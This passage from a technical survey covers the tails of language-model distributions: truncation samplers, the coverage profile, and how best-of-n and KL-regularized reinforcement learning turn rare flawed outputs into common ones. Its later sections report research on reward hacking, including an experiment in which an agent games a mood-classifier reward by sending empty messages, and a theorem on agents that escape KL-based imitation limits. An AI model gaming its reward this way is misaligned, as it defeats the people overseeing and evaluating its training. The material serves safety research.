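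Some of the least readable stories were nonsense to which the model assigned fairly high probability, including one that repeats the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. No person would write this, so measuring log loss on human text would never reveal the problem.

### Searching unfamiliar inputs

These methods fix the prompt and study the range of outputs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead vary the prompt in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate 40-token strings that are nothing like ordinary requests and estimate how often such a string makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens or repeat itself endlessly.

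Their search works in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 10% with the longest responses, all at least 878 tokens. They then generated variations on those prompts, using only variations whose responses also met that cutoff, and again kept the top 10%, which raised the cutoff to 1,719 tokens. The next stage raised it to 8,118. In the last stage, 33.5% of prompts led to responses of 20,000 tokens or more, so the estimated share of random prompts that do so is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. The search used 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such response.

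The estimate was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort. Estimates for ten open models, tested with the same distribution of prompts, ranged from 0.13% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The average estimates agreed with direct sampling in four comparisons.

Eshra and colleagues stress that these figures do not describe ordinary use. They built their prompts from the token embeddings of a small model, and replacing that model with another changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The open models always output their most likely token, so their results cover rare prompts but not rare samples. This is still the most direct of these tests for unfamiliar inputs, and it can compare two models fairly if both receive the same prompts.

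### A checklist

Log loss, the count of low-probability tokens and the entropy gap require only human text and access to the model's token probabilities, so it makes sense to compute them for every model. The other tests take more work and are better suited to specific decisions, such as choosing a loss or approving a release. Tests on generated text should use the sampling settings planned for deployment, with a second run at temperature 1 to examine the model itself.

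| Test | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on human text, split by token frequency | Omission of rare tokens that people do use | Small amounts of scattered nonsense, and anything the model writes after its own mistakes |
| Predicted against actual number of low-probability tokens | A tail that is too heavy or too light overall | Errors that cancel among tokens of similar probability |
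| Small models trained on an artificial language | Both errors, sentence by sentence, for a given loss | Faults of the finished model, and features that real language has and the artificial one lacks |
| Entropy of generated text minus log loss, by position | Derailing in long texts, or too little variety | A balance of implausible mass and omission |
| Importance sampling for a chosen kind of output | Probabilities around one in 10,000 for a given prompt | Other wordings, errors by the judge, and harmful answers that the modified model rarely writes |
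| Staged search over strange prompts | Runaway or repetitive responses to unfamiliar inputs | Failures on other kinds of prompt, and failures that the chosen score doesn't measure |

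## Cutting off the tail when sampling, and what is lost

Even a small probability of picking an implausible token at each step can spoil a long text. Changing how the sampler picks tokens can prevent much of this without retraining, but it can also make some good texts impossible to produce.

### Five ways to cut, and two distributions

Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail without removing it. Truncation rules delete some tokens at each step, rescale the rest so that they sum to one, and draw from those. The common rules differ in what they keep:

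- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p.
- Min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's.
- ε-sampling keeps tokens whose probability is above a fixed level, ε.
- η-sampling, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed, uses either ε or √ε·exp(−h) as its cutoff, whichever is lower. Here h is the entropy of the prediction, so the cutoff falls when many continuations are possible.

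Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. After "My name", it gives "is" a probability of 96%, as GPT-2 does. It gives three good alternatives, "was", "'s" and "isn", 2%, 0.8% and 0.2%, and the other tokens share the remaining 1% evenly. After "The", 2,000 tokens fit equally well and share 90% of the probability, while the 48,000 unsuitable tokens share 10%. The table shows what a sampler would draw from these distributions.

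| Rule | "My name": good alternatives to "is" | "My name": nonsense | "The": good words available | "The": nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3% | 1% | 2,000 | 10% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.5% | 0.001% | 2,000 | 1.1% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 3% | 0.0007% | 40 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 5.3% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| ε-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | 3% | 0 | 0 | none left to draw |
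| η-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | 3% | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |

Top-p with a threshold of 0.95 stops at "is", which brings the total probability to 0.96. This would remove an alternative with a probability of almost 0.04, about 2,000 times what each token would get if probability were spread evenly over the vocabulary. After "The", top-p keeps too many tokens. The suitable words have a total probability of only 0.90, so it adds 24,000 unsuitable tokens to reach 0.95.

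Min-p handles "The" well but also removes every alternative to "is". Its cutoff for "is" is 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.048, and the alternatives' combined probability is lower than that. Lowering the fraction from 0.05 to 0.01 restores "was" but not the other two.

η-sampling gets both cases right, but the example suits it, because the nonsense is perfectly even. As described earlier, GPT-2 gives some implausible tokens more probability than plausible ones after "Taylor", and no cutoff based on probability alone can separate those. Still, human readers found long documents written with η-sampling more plausible than those written with earlier rules.

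These small deletions add up. Suppose a text has 100 positions like the one after "My name". A source that never writes nonsense picks an alternative to "is" about 3% of the time, so about 95% of its texts contain at least one alternative. Neither top-p at 0.95 nor min-p at 0.05 can produce any of those texts. Without truncation, the model can still produce all of them, each with 37% of its true probability.

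### Does min-p beat simpler rules?

Min-p's advantage over top-p is clearest at high temperatures. In the "My name" example, raising the temperature to 2 increases the total probability of the nonsense from 1% to 95%. Truncating with top-p at 0.95 still leaves 94% of the remaining probability on nonsense, while min-p at 0.05 removes all the nonsense and keeps "is", "was" and "'s".

The reason is that a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. Min-p with fraction b, applied afterwards, therefore keeps the tokens whose original probability was at least b^T of the top token's. With b = 0.05, that means one in 20 at temperature 1, one in 400 at temperature 2, and one in 8,000 at temperature 3. The cutoff loosens, but it stays tied to the top token. (Some software truncates first and applies the temperature second, in which case the temperature doesn't affect which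 tokens survive.)

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p and reported that it improved both quality and diversity. The table gives the paper's accuracy figures, in percent, for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p, 0.9 | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
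| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

Min-p is far ahead at temperature 1.5, but top-p at 0.7 has the best score in the table, so someone who only wanted right answers would lower the temperature. The case for min-p therefore depends on whether high temperatures add enough variety to be worth the lost accuracy, which Nguyen and colleagues assessed partly through human ratings.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed those ratings and found that the original paper had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling without truncation. They then ran 12 tests of whether min-p scored higher than a rival on quality or diversity. Five were significant on their own, and one remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. The min-p researchers responded with a second human study, in which min-p outscored its rivals only under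 settings where it scored lower than it did under other settings.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families on GSM8K, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, at 31 temperatures. When they tried the same number of settings for every sampler, min-p's best score was about the same as the others'. With a different prompt format, min-p scored higher than the other samplers on 2 of 12 models. This comparison uses each sampler's best temperature, so it doesn't contradict the finding that min-p does better at a fixed high temperature.

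The latest evidence mostly reconciles the two sides. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested 13 open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six fragile models lost points because they ran on until they hit the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers.

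On the four fragile models that La Rosa tested with truncation, every truncation rule raised accuracy at temperature 1.3, and the best rule for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. On six models that held their accuracy, no rule showed a convincing gain at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per task, the true gain could be as large as 9 points. Mistral 7B fits the pattern in the table above because it had already lost 12 points by temperature 1.0 without truncation.

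Newer rules try to make the cutoff independent of temperature. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) looks for a sharp drop in the sorted logits and cuts there, and reports good results at extreme temperatures. But according to La Rosa, top-k, top-p and min-p score within a point of one another on GSM8K at temperature 1.0 in the same paper. So at the temperatures most systems use, there is little reason to prefer one rule for accuracy on single answers. These results don't show how truncation affects someone who draws many samples, which La Rosa did not test.

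### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a way to measure what such a user loses. Draw a prompt and a response from the source, and divide the source's probability for the response by the model's. The coverage profile at N is the chance that this ratio is at least N:

Cov(N) = P( q(y|x) / p(y|x) ≥ N ), with y drawn from the source q.

Lower is better. If Cov(100) is 5%, the model underrates 5% of the source's responses at least a hundredfold.

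In the text with 100 positions like "My name", the model without truncation underestimates the probability of every source text by a factor of 2.7, so its profile is zero from N = 3 upwards. Top-p at 0.95 gives 95% of the source's texts a probability of zero, so its profile is at least 95% at every N, and drawing more samples can't produce those texts. But the effect of keeping all the nonsense grows with length, and with 1,000 such positions the factor is about 23,000. For coverage, the best rule would remove the nonsense and keep the alternatives, as η-sampling does in this example.

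The profile matters for best-of-n because a response that the model underrates M-fold takes about M times as many samples to find. Chen and colleagues show that if Cov(M) is at most one half, 2M·ln(1/δ) samples are enough for best-of-n to come within Cov(M) + δ of the source's success rate. For example, if Cov(100) is 5% and δ is 1%, best-of-n with about 921 samples falls at most six percentage points short of the source.

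They also prove a converse. Suppose the only correct responses are those to which the model gives at most 1/(2N) of the source's probability. The source writes one of them with probability Cov(2N), and the model does so with probability at most Cov(2N)/(2N). N samples from the model therefore include a correct response with probability at most Cov(2N)/2, so best-of-N falls short of the source's success rate by at least Cov(2N)/2. This is a worst case, and a real task may have other correct answers that the model finds easily.

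The source also has to be good at the task. If it answers correctly only 10% of the time, the guarantee requires ten times as many samples and allows ten times as much error.

### Why KL divergence is a poor guide

KL divergence is the average of the log of the same ratio, and the coverage profile describes how often that log is large. A small average limits how often large values can occur, which gives the bound

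Cov(N) ≤ KL / ln(N/e), for N above e.

Here KL is the divergence over the whole response, so it usually grows with length. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token gives a KL divergence of 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bound then guarantees a coverage profile of 10% or less only if N is at least about 10⁴⁴.

The bound is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions, but models with the same KL divergence of 5 nats can behave very differently. One might give every response a probability 148 times too low, so that a few hundred times as many samples would make up for it. Another might be nearly perfect on 95% of responses but give the other 5% probabilities 10⁴³ times too low. It would do well on most tasks with very few samples, but more samples would hardly ever help with the remaining tasks.

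KL divergence and the coverage profile can differ greatly for a rare yes-or-no event. Suppose "yes" has a true probability of one in 1,000, and the model's estimate is the frequency of "yes" in its training data. With 500 examples, there is a 61% chance that none of them is a "yes". The model then gives "yes" a probability of zero, which makes its KL divergence infinite, but its coverage profile is only 0.1% at every N because that is the true probability of "yes". With 10,000 examples, "yes" appears about ten times, and there is a 97% chance that the model's estimate is at least half the true value.

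Chen and colleagues show that the coverage profile in this example is at most of order 1/n after n training examples, whatever the true probability. This is reassuring on average, but a user who needs the missing outcome will never get it. When there are many different rare outcomes, the missing mass can add up to a large share of what the source produces.

### How log loss favours coverage

If a model gives a training example N times less probability than the source does, its log loss on that example is ln N higher than the source's. A model that underrates 5% of the source's responses a thousandfold will typically do the same to about 5% of the training examples, which adds about 0.35 nats per example to its average loss. It can compensate only by giving other examples more probability than the source does. Chen and colleagues prove that how much it can compensate depends on the flexibility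 of the model family and the amount of data, with no explicit penalty for the length of the text. The model with the lowest training loss therefore can't badly underrate many responses, even if its KL divergence is huge.

The bound on the coverage profile has two parts. The first shrinks as ln N grows, because log loss penalizes larger underestimates more. The second accounts for missing mass, which log loss on the observed data cannot measure. The first part depends on log loss having no upper limit. Under a bounded loss such as the Brier score, the penalty for a millionfold underestimate is hardly larger than for a thousandfold one, so the same argument would not tighten the bound further at large N.

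The proof assumes that the true distribution is among the available models and that training finds the one with the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues relax both assumptions in special cases. For simple models with fixed features, they show that coverage can worsen with length after a single pass of plain gradient descent, and that rescaling each gradient by its size removes this dependence. They suspect that Adam, which also rescales its steps, has a similar benefit, but they don't prove it.

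### When log loss improves and coverage worsens

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each prompt lists a graph's connections, and the response is a path from the start to the target. The graphs have eight intermediate layers, and at two of them the path can go through either an odd-numbered or an even-numbered node. In 90% of the fine-tuning examples, the path follows one rule for this choice, and in the other 10% it follows the opposite rule. Which rule applies can be calculated from the prompt, but the calculation is too hard for the model to learn.

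KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, but the coverage profile improved at first and then worsened. Coverage was best at a checkpoint where the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well. For large N, the coverage profile predicted success in N attempts better than KL divergence did. For small N, the two predicted it about equally well.

A simplified calculation shows why. Compare a model that gives each rule a probability of 0.5 with one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

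| Model | Excess log loss (nats) | Success in 2 samples | Success in 5 | Success in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 91% | 94% | 96.5% |

Log loss is working correctly here. A model that can't distinguish which rule applies should assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and any strictly proper score would favor the same probabilities. But someone who can check ten answers does better with a model that divides its guesses more evenly. The experiment is small, and the researchers designed it to produce this conflict, so it shows that the conflict can happen but not how common it is in large models.

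A second experiment varied the length of the paths. About 5% of the graphs followed a rule too hard to learn, with a choice to make at half of the layers. A model that guessed at each choice would give the source's path a probability 16 times too low with 8 layers and 4,096 times too low with 24. Going from 8 layers to 24 would triple its KL divergence, but the share of responses given too little probability would stay at about 5%. The trained models behaved much like this. Their KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, but their coverage profile did not.

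### Choosing a checkpoint for coverage

Nobody can compute the coverage profile for real text, because the source's probabilities are unknown. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints that uses only held-out examples. For each checkpoint and each rival, they count how often the rival gives an example at least N times as much probability as the checkpoint does. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is the lowest.

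With N = 4, the tournament would choose the 0.5/0.5 model in the table, while held-out log loss would choose the other model. On the 10% of examples that follow the rarer rule, the 0.5/0.5 model gives the right path five times the probability that the other model does, while the other model's advantage is never more than 1.8-fold. In the graph experiment, too, the tournament picked checkpoints that succeeded more often in N attempts than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

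The method takes little extra computation, since most evaluations already compute these probabilities. But it only compares the candidates, so if every checkpoint has lost the same responses, the counts won't reveal the loss. A more elaborate version also uses samples from the models and has stronger guarantees when N is small.

### Choosing a cutoff by use

When a model gives a single response to a question with a checkable answer, the temperature matters more than the truncation rule. La Rosa suggests raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 and counting how many responses hit the length limit or omit the final answer, a test that needs no answer key. If the count hardly changes, a standard cutoff will make little difference at ordinary temperatures. If it rises sharply, either a lower temperature or a cutoff will recover most of the lost accuracy. These results come from models with at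 most 12 billion parameters and with their reasoning modes off, so the test is worth repeating on the system in question.

When a reliable checker can filter many samples, nonsense only wastes some of them, but further sampling can't recover an alternative that the cutoff removed. This is a reason to start with a loose cutoff, or none, and tighten it only if too many samples go wrong. Top-p at 0.95 is a risky default here because it removes the most alternatives where the model is confident.

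The best temperature depends on how many samples are drawn. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how often four models solved coding, mathematics and reasoning questions, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The best temperature also varied by question. At some sample sizes, an ideal mix of temperatures did about 10% better than any single temperature used for all sample sizes, but choosing one temperature for each sample size came close to the mix.

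A single temperature can work well across different questions for two reasons. First, if two questions have different best temperatures, giving each temperature half the samples halves the useful attempts at both questions. A compromise temperature does better unless its success rate per sample is less than half that of the best temperature. Second, the choice of temperature affects the outcome for only some questions. With 50 samples at any reasonable temperature, a model will almost certainly solve a question that usually takes two attempts and fail one that usually takes 10,000. Orly and colleagues found that the chosen temperature therefore worked well even when the tuning questions were much easier or harder overall than the final ones. They report that their analysis also applies to min-p's cutoff, which can be tuned in the same way.

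If the samples will be used for further training, it is usually safest not to truncate. In reinforcement learning, the trainer often corrects for differences between the sampling distribution and the current model by dividing one probability by the other. With top-p below 1, a deleted token has zero probability during sampling but a positive probability in the trainer, so this correction fails. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two remedies. The trainer can apply the same deletions when it computes probabilities, or the sampler can use temperature 1 and no truncation, as in the paper's experiments.

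Training can lose coverage even without truncation. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic method of raising the probability of rewarded responses. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, a decent one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 70%, and a bad one has a reward of 0 and a probability of 20%. A small REINFORCE step raises the average reward but lowers the probability of the best response, because the decent one is much more common and therefore gains faster.

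Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model needs at most six samples on average to find the best response, yet training makes that response exponentially rare before it recovers. A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-perfect reward is also too weak to keep the best response from becoming rare. They instead keep the penalty strong and repeatedly replace the base model in it with the latest version of the trained model. For several methods of this kind, they prove that the amount of sampling and training needed depends on the base model's coverage. Average reward can rise while coverage falls, so success over many samples is also worth tracking during such training.

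## How selection and reinforcement learning amplify implausible mass

Optimizing a model for a reward can make even a one-in-a-million output common, because optimization favours highly rated outputs however rare they are. If the reward function scores a bad output too highly, a small amount of implausible mass can grow into most of what the model writes.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the true value of a response as the predicted reward plus an error. This error can be small on typical responses and large on strange ones, which were rare in the reward model's training data. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between predicted and true reward grows as optimization gets stronger, across training methods and model sizes.

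### The arithmetic for one flawed output

Suppose the base model gives some bad output a probability e of one in a million, and the reward function scores it above every other output.

Best-of-n returns this output whenever it is among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. That is about 1% with 10,000 samples and 63% with a million. For any reward function, the probability of returning this output is at most ne, because best-of-n can only return outputs it has sampled.

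Selecting block by block can increase a text's probability more than selecting among whole responses. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyses a blockwise version, which picks the best of n continuations for each block of tokens. Each pick can multiply a block's probability by up to n, so picking the best of 10 for four blocks in a row can multiply a text's probability by up to 10,000 after drawing only 40 blocks.

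KL-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward minus a penalty β times the KL divergence from the new policy to the base model. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another changes nothing to first order. So the reward minus β times the log of the ratio between new and old probability must be the same for every output. Rearranging gives

new probability = base probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

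where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, spells out the consequence for any two outputs: training multiplies the odds between them by exp(reward gap/β). If the flawed output scores 1 point more than all the others, the optimum looks like this:

| Penalty β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the flawed output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
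| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The flawed output goes from rare to nearly certain over a narrow range of KL penalties. The tipping point is the reward gap divided by ln(1/e), where e is the base model's probability of producing the flawed output. Here it is 0.072. A policy that always produces the flawed output has a KL divergence of ln(1/e), or 13.8 nats, from the base model. A penalty of 0.1 therefore subtracts 1.38 points of reward, more than the 1 point gained, while a penalty of 0.05 subtracts only 0.69. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, 13.8 nats averages 0.014 nats per token, which could easily be mistaken for a negligible change.

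By the same formulas, if a different loss reduced e to one in a billion, best-of-10,000 would return the flawed output a thousandth as often. Reinforcement learning would benefit much less, because the tipping point depends on the logarithm of e and would fall only from 0.072 to 0.048. The flawed output would still have a probability of 33% at a penalty of 0.05 and 99% at a penalty of 0.04.

Two things limit this amplification. Most nonsense gets a low reward, so optimization removes it, and e should be the total probability of only the outputs that the reward function overrates. The formula also describes the optimum, but training can only reinforce outputs that it samples. An output with a probability of one in a trillion will probably never appear in a run of a million samples, unless training first makes similar outputs more common.

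### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, an idea from the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, ranks the base model's outputs by reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. This multiplies an output's probability by at most 1/q, so the flawed output's probability is at most e/q. When q is one in 10,000, this limit is 1%, the same as for best-of-10,000. For the same reason, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base model's.

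The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling from a generative model trained on human behaviour, but expresses doubt that this would gain much. A quantilizer with q at one in 10,000 needs about 10,000 samples per answer. A smaller q makes the answers more capable but weakens the guarantee on expected harm. A comment on the essay adds that the guarantee needs an upper bound on the harm of any single output. If one output in a billion were as harmful as a trillion ordinary mistakes, the base model's expected harm would already be large, and a limit of 10,000 times that harm would offer little protection.

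The quantilizer's bound is relative to the model's probabilities, not those of the person being modeled, so it is useful only if the model's tail is accurate. A person might never write the flawed output, but if the model of that person gives it a probability of one in a million, the quantilizer may return it 1% of the time.

### When the likeliest translation was empty

Machine translation had this problem in the 2010s without any separate reward function. Translation systems searched for the most probable output under the model, usually with beam search, which can miss that output. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search that was guaranteed to find it. Adding a word can only lower a text's probability, so their search could stop extending any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one.

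Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) ran exact search, which always finds the model's likeliest output, on 2,169 English sentences with a model trained to translate into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the likeliest translation was empty, containing only the end-of-sentence token. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, it was almost always empty. The BLEU score fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search. Beam search produced usable translations because it failed to find the likeliest output for 57.7% of the sentences.

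The empty translation had a low probability even when it beat a reference translation. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, measured its probability in German-to-English models. Without label smoothing, its average log probability was −8.94, or about one in 7,600. A reference translation averaged −0.40 per token, so one with 20 tokens would have a probability of about one in 3,000 and would win. With 10% smoothing, the empty translation became slightly less likely, at one in 12,000, but the 20-token translation fell to one in 27,000 and lost, because smoothing takes a little probability from every token.

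Sampling almost never produced an empty translation. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) drew 1,000 samples per sentence and found an empty translation for only 7% to 29% of held-out sentences, depending on the dataset. Those sentences averaged 1.2 empty translations per 1,000 samples. Good translations were far more probable as a group, but their probability was split among thousands of wordings, and a search for the single most likely output doesn't add up the probabilities of different wordings.

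The model gave empty translations a probability of one in 12,000, although the training data contained none. Shi and colleagues trace this to the end token, which is very common and the same for sentences of every length. Because the model has learned to use this token after a full translation, it also gives it some probability at the first position. When they gave each sentence length its own end token, the log probability of the empty translation fell from −9.4 to −30.7, and the share of empty outputs in a beam search with 512 candidates fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. They tested only 200 sentences per language pair, but the effect was large.

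Modifying the search worked less well. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as its source, many were only slightly longer than that minimum. Dividing each log probability by the length of the text corrected the lengths, but exact search scored slightly lower than ordinary beam search (36.4 against 37.0 on the sentences they could test).

Changing the training loss helped. In *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, Peters and Martins (2021) compared models trained using softmax and log loss to models trained using entmax, which allows probabilities of exactly zero, and its corresponding loss. They counted how often the empty translation was more probable than the one beam search found.

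| Training | Range over six translation directions |
|---|---|
| Log loss | 4% to 23% |
| Log loss, 10% smoothing | 22% to 54% |
| Entmax loss | 0.03% to 0.9% |
| Entmax loss, 10% smoothing | 0.7% to 44% |

The unsmoothed entmax models also had higher BLEU scores than the unsmoothed log-loss models in all six directions. *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) found a similar difference on a larger English-German dataset, with 29.8% for softmax and 0.2% for entmax. Smoothing improved calibration in Peters and Martins' tests, but their measure is based only on the most likely token at each step, so it could not detect the heavier tail.

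### Close to the imitator, far from the person

A KL penalty keeps the optimized model close to the base model. Developers usually also want it to behave like the people whose text trained the base model, because those people would not do certain things. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a model can stay close to the base model and still do things those people would not do.

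Suppose a demonstrator never does X, and an imitator gives X a probability of 0.5%, as in the earlier example of hedging between two hypotheses. The imitator's excess log loss is only 0.005 nats, which is excellent by the usual measure. An agent that always does X has a KL divergence of 5.3 nats from the imitator and an infinite one from the demonstrator. Log loss makes the divergence from demonstrator to imitator small, and the KL penalty limits the divergence from agent to imitator, but together they don't limit the divergence from agent to demonstrator.

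The paper's main theorem concerns the Solomonoff-style imitator mentioned earlier, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. The imitator is trained on the actions of trusted people for a while, and then an agent regularized to the imitator takes over. According to the theorem, once something unprecedented happens, for any level of reward below the maximum there is a policy that exceeds that level from then on while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator. This limit depends on the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and the target level of reward, plus a constant. It does not depend on how the trusted people behaved or how long the agent will keep acting.

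The proof takes any program that predicts the demonstrators well and adds an instruction to start maximizing reward if the new event occurs. This makes the program L bits longer, so its initial weight is smaller by a factor of 2^L. The two programs make identical predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of data from before then can change the ratio between their weights. When the event occurs, at least 2^−L of the imitator's probability is on programs that now maximize reward. An agent can therefore adopt that behaviour for a one-time penalty of at most L bits, or 0.69L nats.

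More training data would help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a particular round-numbered time step, for example, is a new event with a very short description. An agent with a KL budget for its whole lifetime could imitate people faithfully until such an event and then use the budget to depart from imitation.

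The conclusion assumes an ideal imitator, which is impossible to compute. The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it. Cohen and colleagues also assume that such a policy would be harmful, citing earlier work on agents that maximize flawed rewards. The size of L matters too. A budget of 20 nats allows only 29 bits, which is too short for most useful programs, so the theorem doesn't show that a budget that small would fail. It is more relevant to agents that act for a long time with a budget that grows with every step.

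A different strictly proper loss would not help this imitator, because averaging over hypotheses is already optimal under all of them.

### The teacher that fell silent

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral's base model wrote the student's side of a conversation, and the agent wrote the teacher's. A small classifier rated the mood of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The agent was a single trained layer on top of Mixtral, which also served as the base model for the KL limit. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

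They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They then enforced a total KL budget for each episode instead, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to get an empty reply, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty replies use few tokens, so many of them fit into an episode and their rewards add up. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more. The first few empty messages used most of the budget. After that, the transcript itself made further empty messages likely under the base model, so continuing used almost none of the budget.

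GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and picked the better one.

| Comparison | Share judged better | Share judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% against 88.7% | 4.0% against 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% against 84.7% | 29.0% against 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% against 82.3% | 14.3% against 85.7% |

When the researchers doubled the episode length and kept the budget the same, the share of empty messages stayed level for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, even though the divergence per token halved. They also argue that the agents moved further from real people than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain only if the base model gives it a probability of at least 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence.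 Their doubt is reasonable, but they did not measure how often real teachers do this.

The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern unlike human behavior with a modest, one-time increase in KL divergence. It does not test the theorem, since Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, the situation was not especially novel, and this particular reward favored silence. The natural comparison would have been an agent regularized to real teachers, but nobody can compute the probabilities of real teachers' actions.

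Ordinary networks can also fail in the opposite way. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained imitators on demonstrations of simulated robot tasks by maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimizing log loss. Each imitator predicted an action and a margin of error. Away from the demonstrations, where a Bayesian imitator would be unsure, the margin shrank almost to zero. The KL penalty for differing from the imitator's action by a given amount grows with the inverse square of that margin, so a margin ten times smaller makes the penalty a hundred times larger. Reinforcement learning became slow and unstable because the penalty pulled the agent toward arbitrary actions that the imitator predicted with great confidence.

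They fixed this with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. That suits an agent that has to explore, but Cohen and colleagues worry about exactly this wider uncertainty when an agent might exploit a flawed reward. Someone who regularizes to an imitator therefore needs to know which error it makes on unfamiliar inputs, and they can't infer that for a particular network from a theory of ideal imitators.

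### Choosing what to limit

KL divergence is one way to measure how far a policy has moved. For a fair comparison with other measures, each limit in the next table is just loose enough to allow a quantilizer with q = 1/10,000. The last two columns give the highest probability that a policy within the limit can assign to the flawed output.

| Quantity limited | Limit | If e is one in a million | If e is one in a billion |
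|---|---|---|---|
| Growth factor of any output's probability | 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9,999 | 10% | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 9.2 nats | 71% | 48% |
| Total variation distance | 0.9999 | 99.99% | 99.99% |

The chi-squared divergence is the average squared ratio of new to old probability, taken under the base model, minus one. Squaring makes it rise sharply when a rare output becomes much more likely. Making a one-in-a-million output certain gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of nearly a million.

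The last column shows how much a cleaner base model lowers the worst case under each limit. Cutting e a thousandfold cuts the worst case a thousandfold under a growth limit, about 32-fold under chi-squared, by a third under KL, and not at all under total variation. The choice of training loss therefore matters much more to someone who uses best-of-n than to someone who relies on a loose KL limit.

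Total variation is the worst choice of limit here, even when the limit is tight. A 1% limit lets an agent move 1% of its probability to any output, including one to which the base model gives zero probability. A KL limit at least keeps such outputs at zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that gain probability are those that are optimal for the flawed reward, even if the base model imitates people perfectly.

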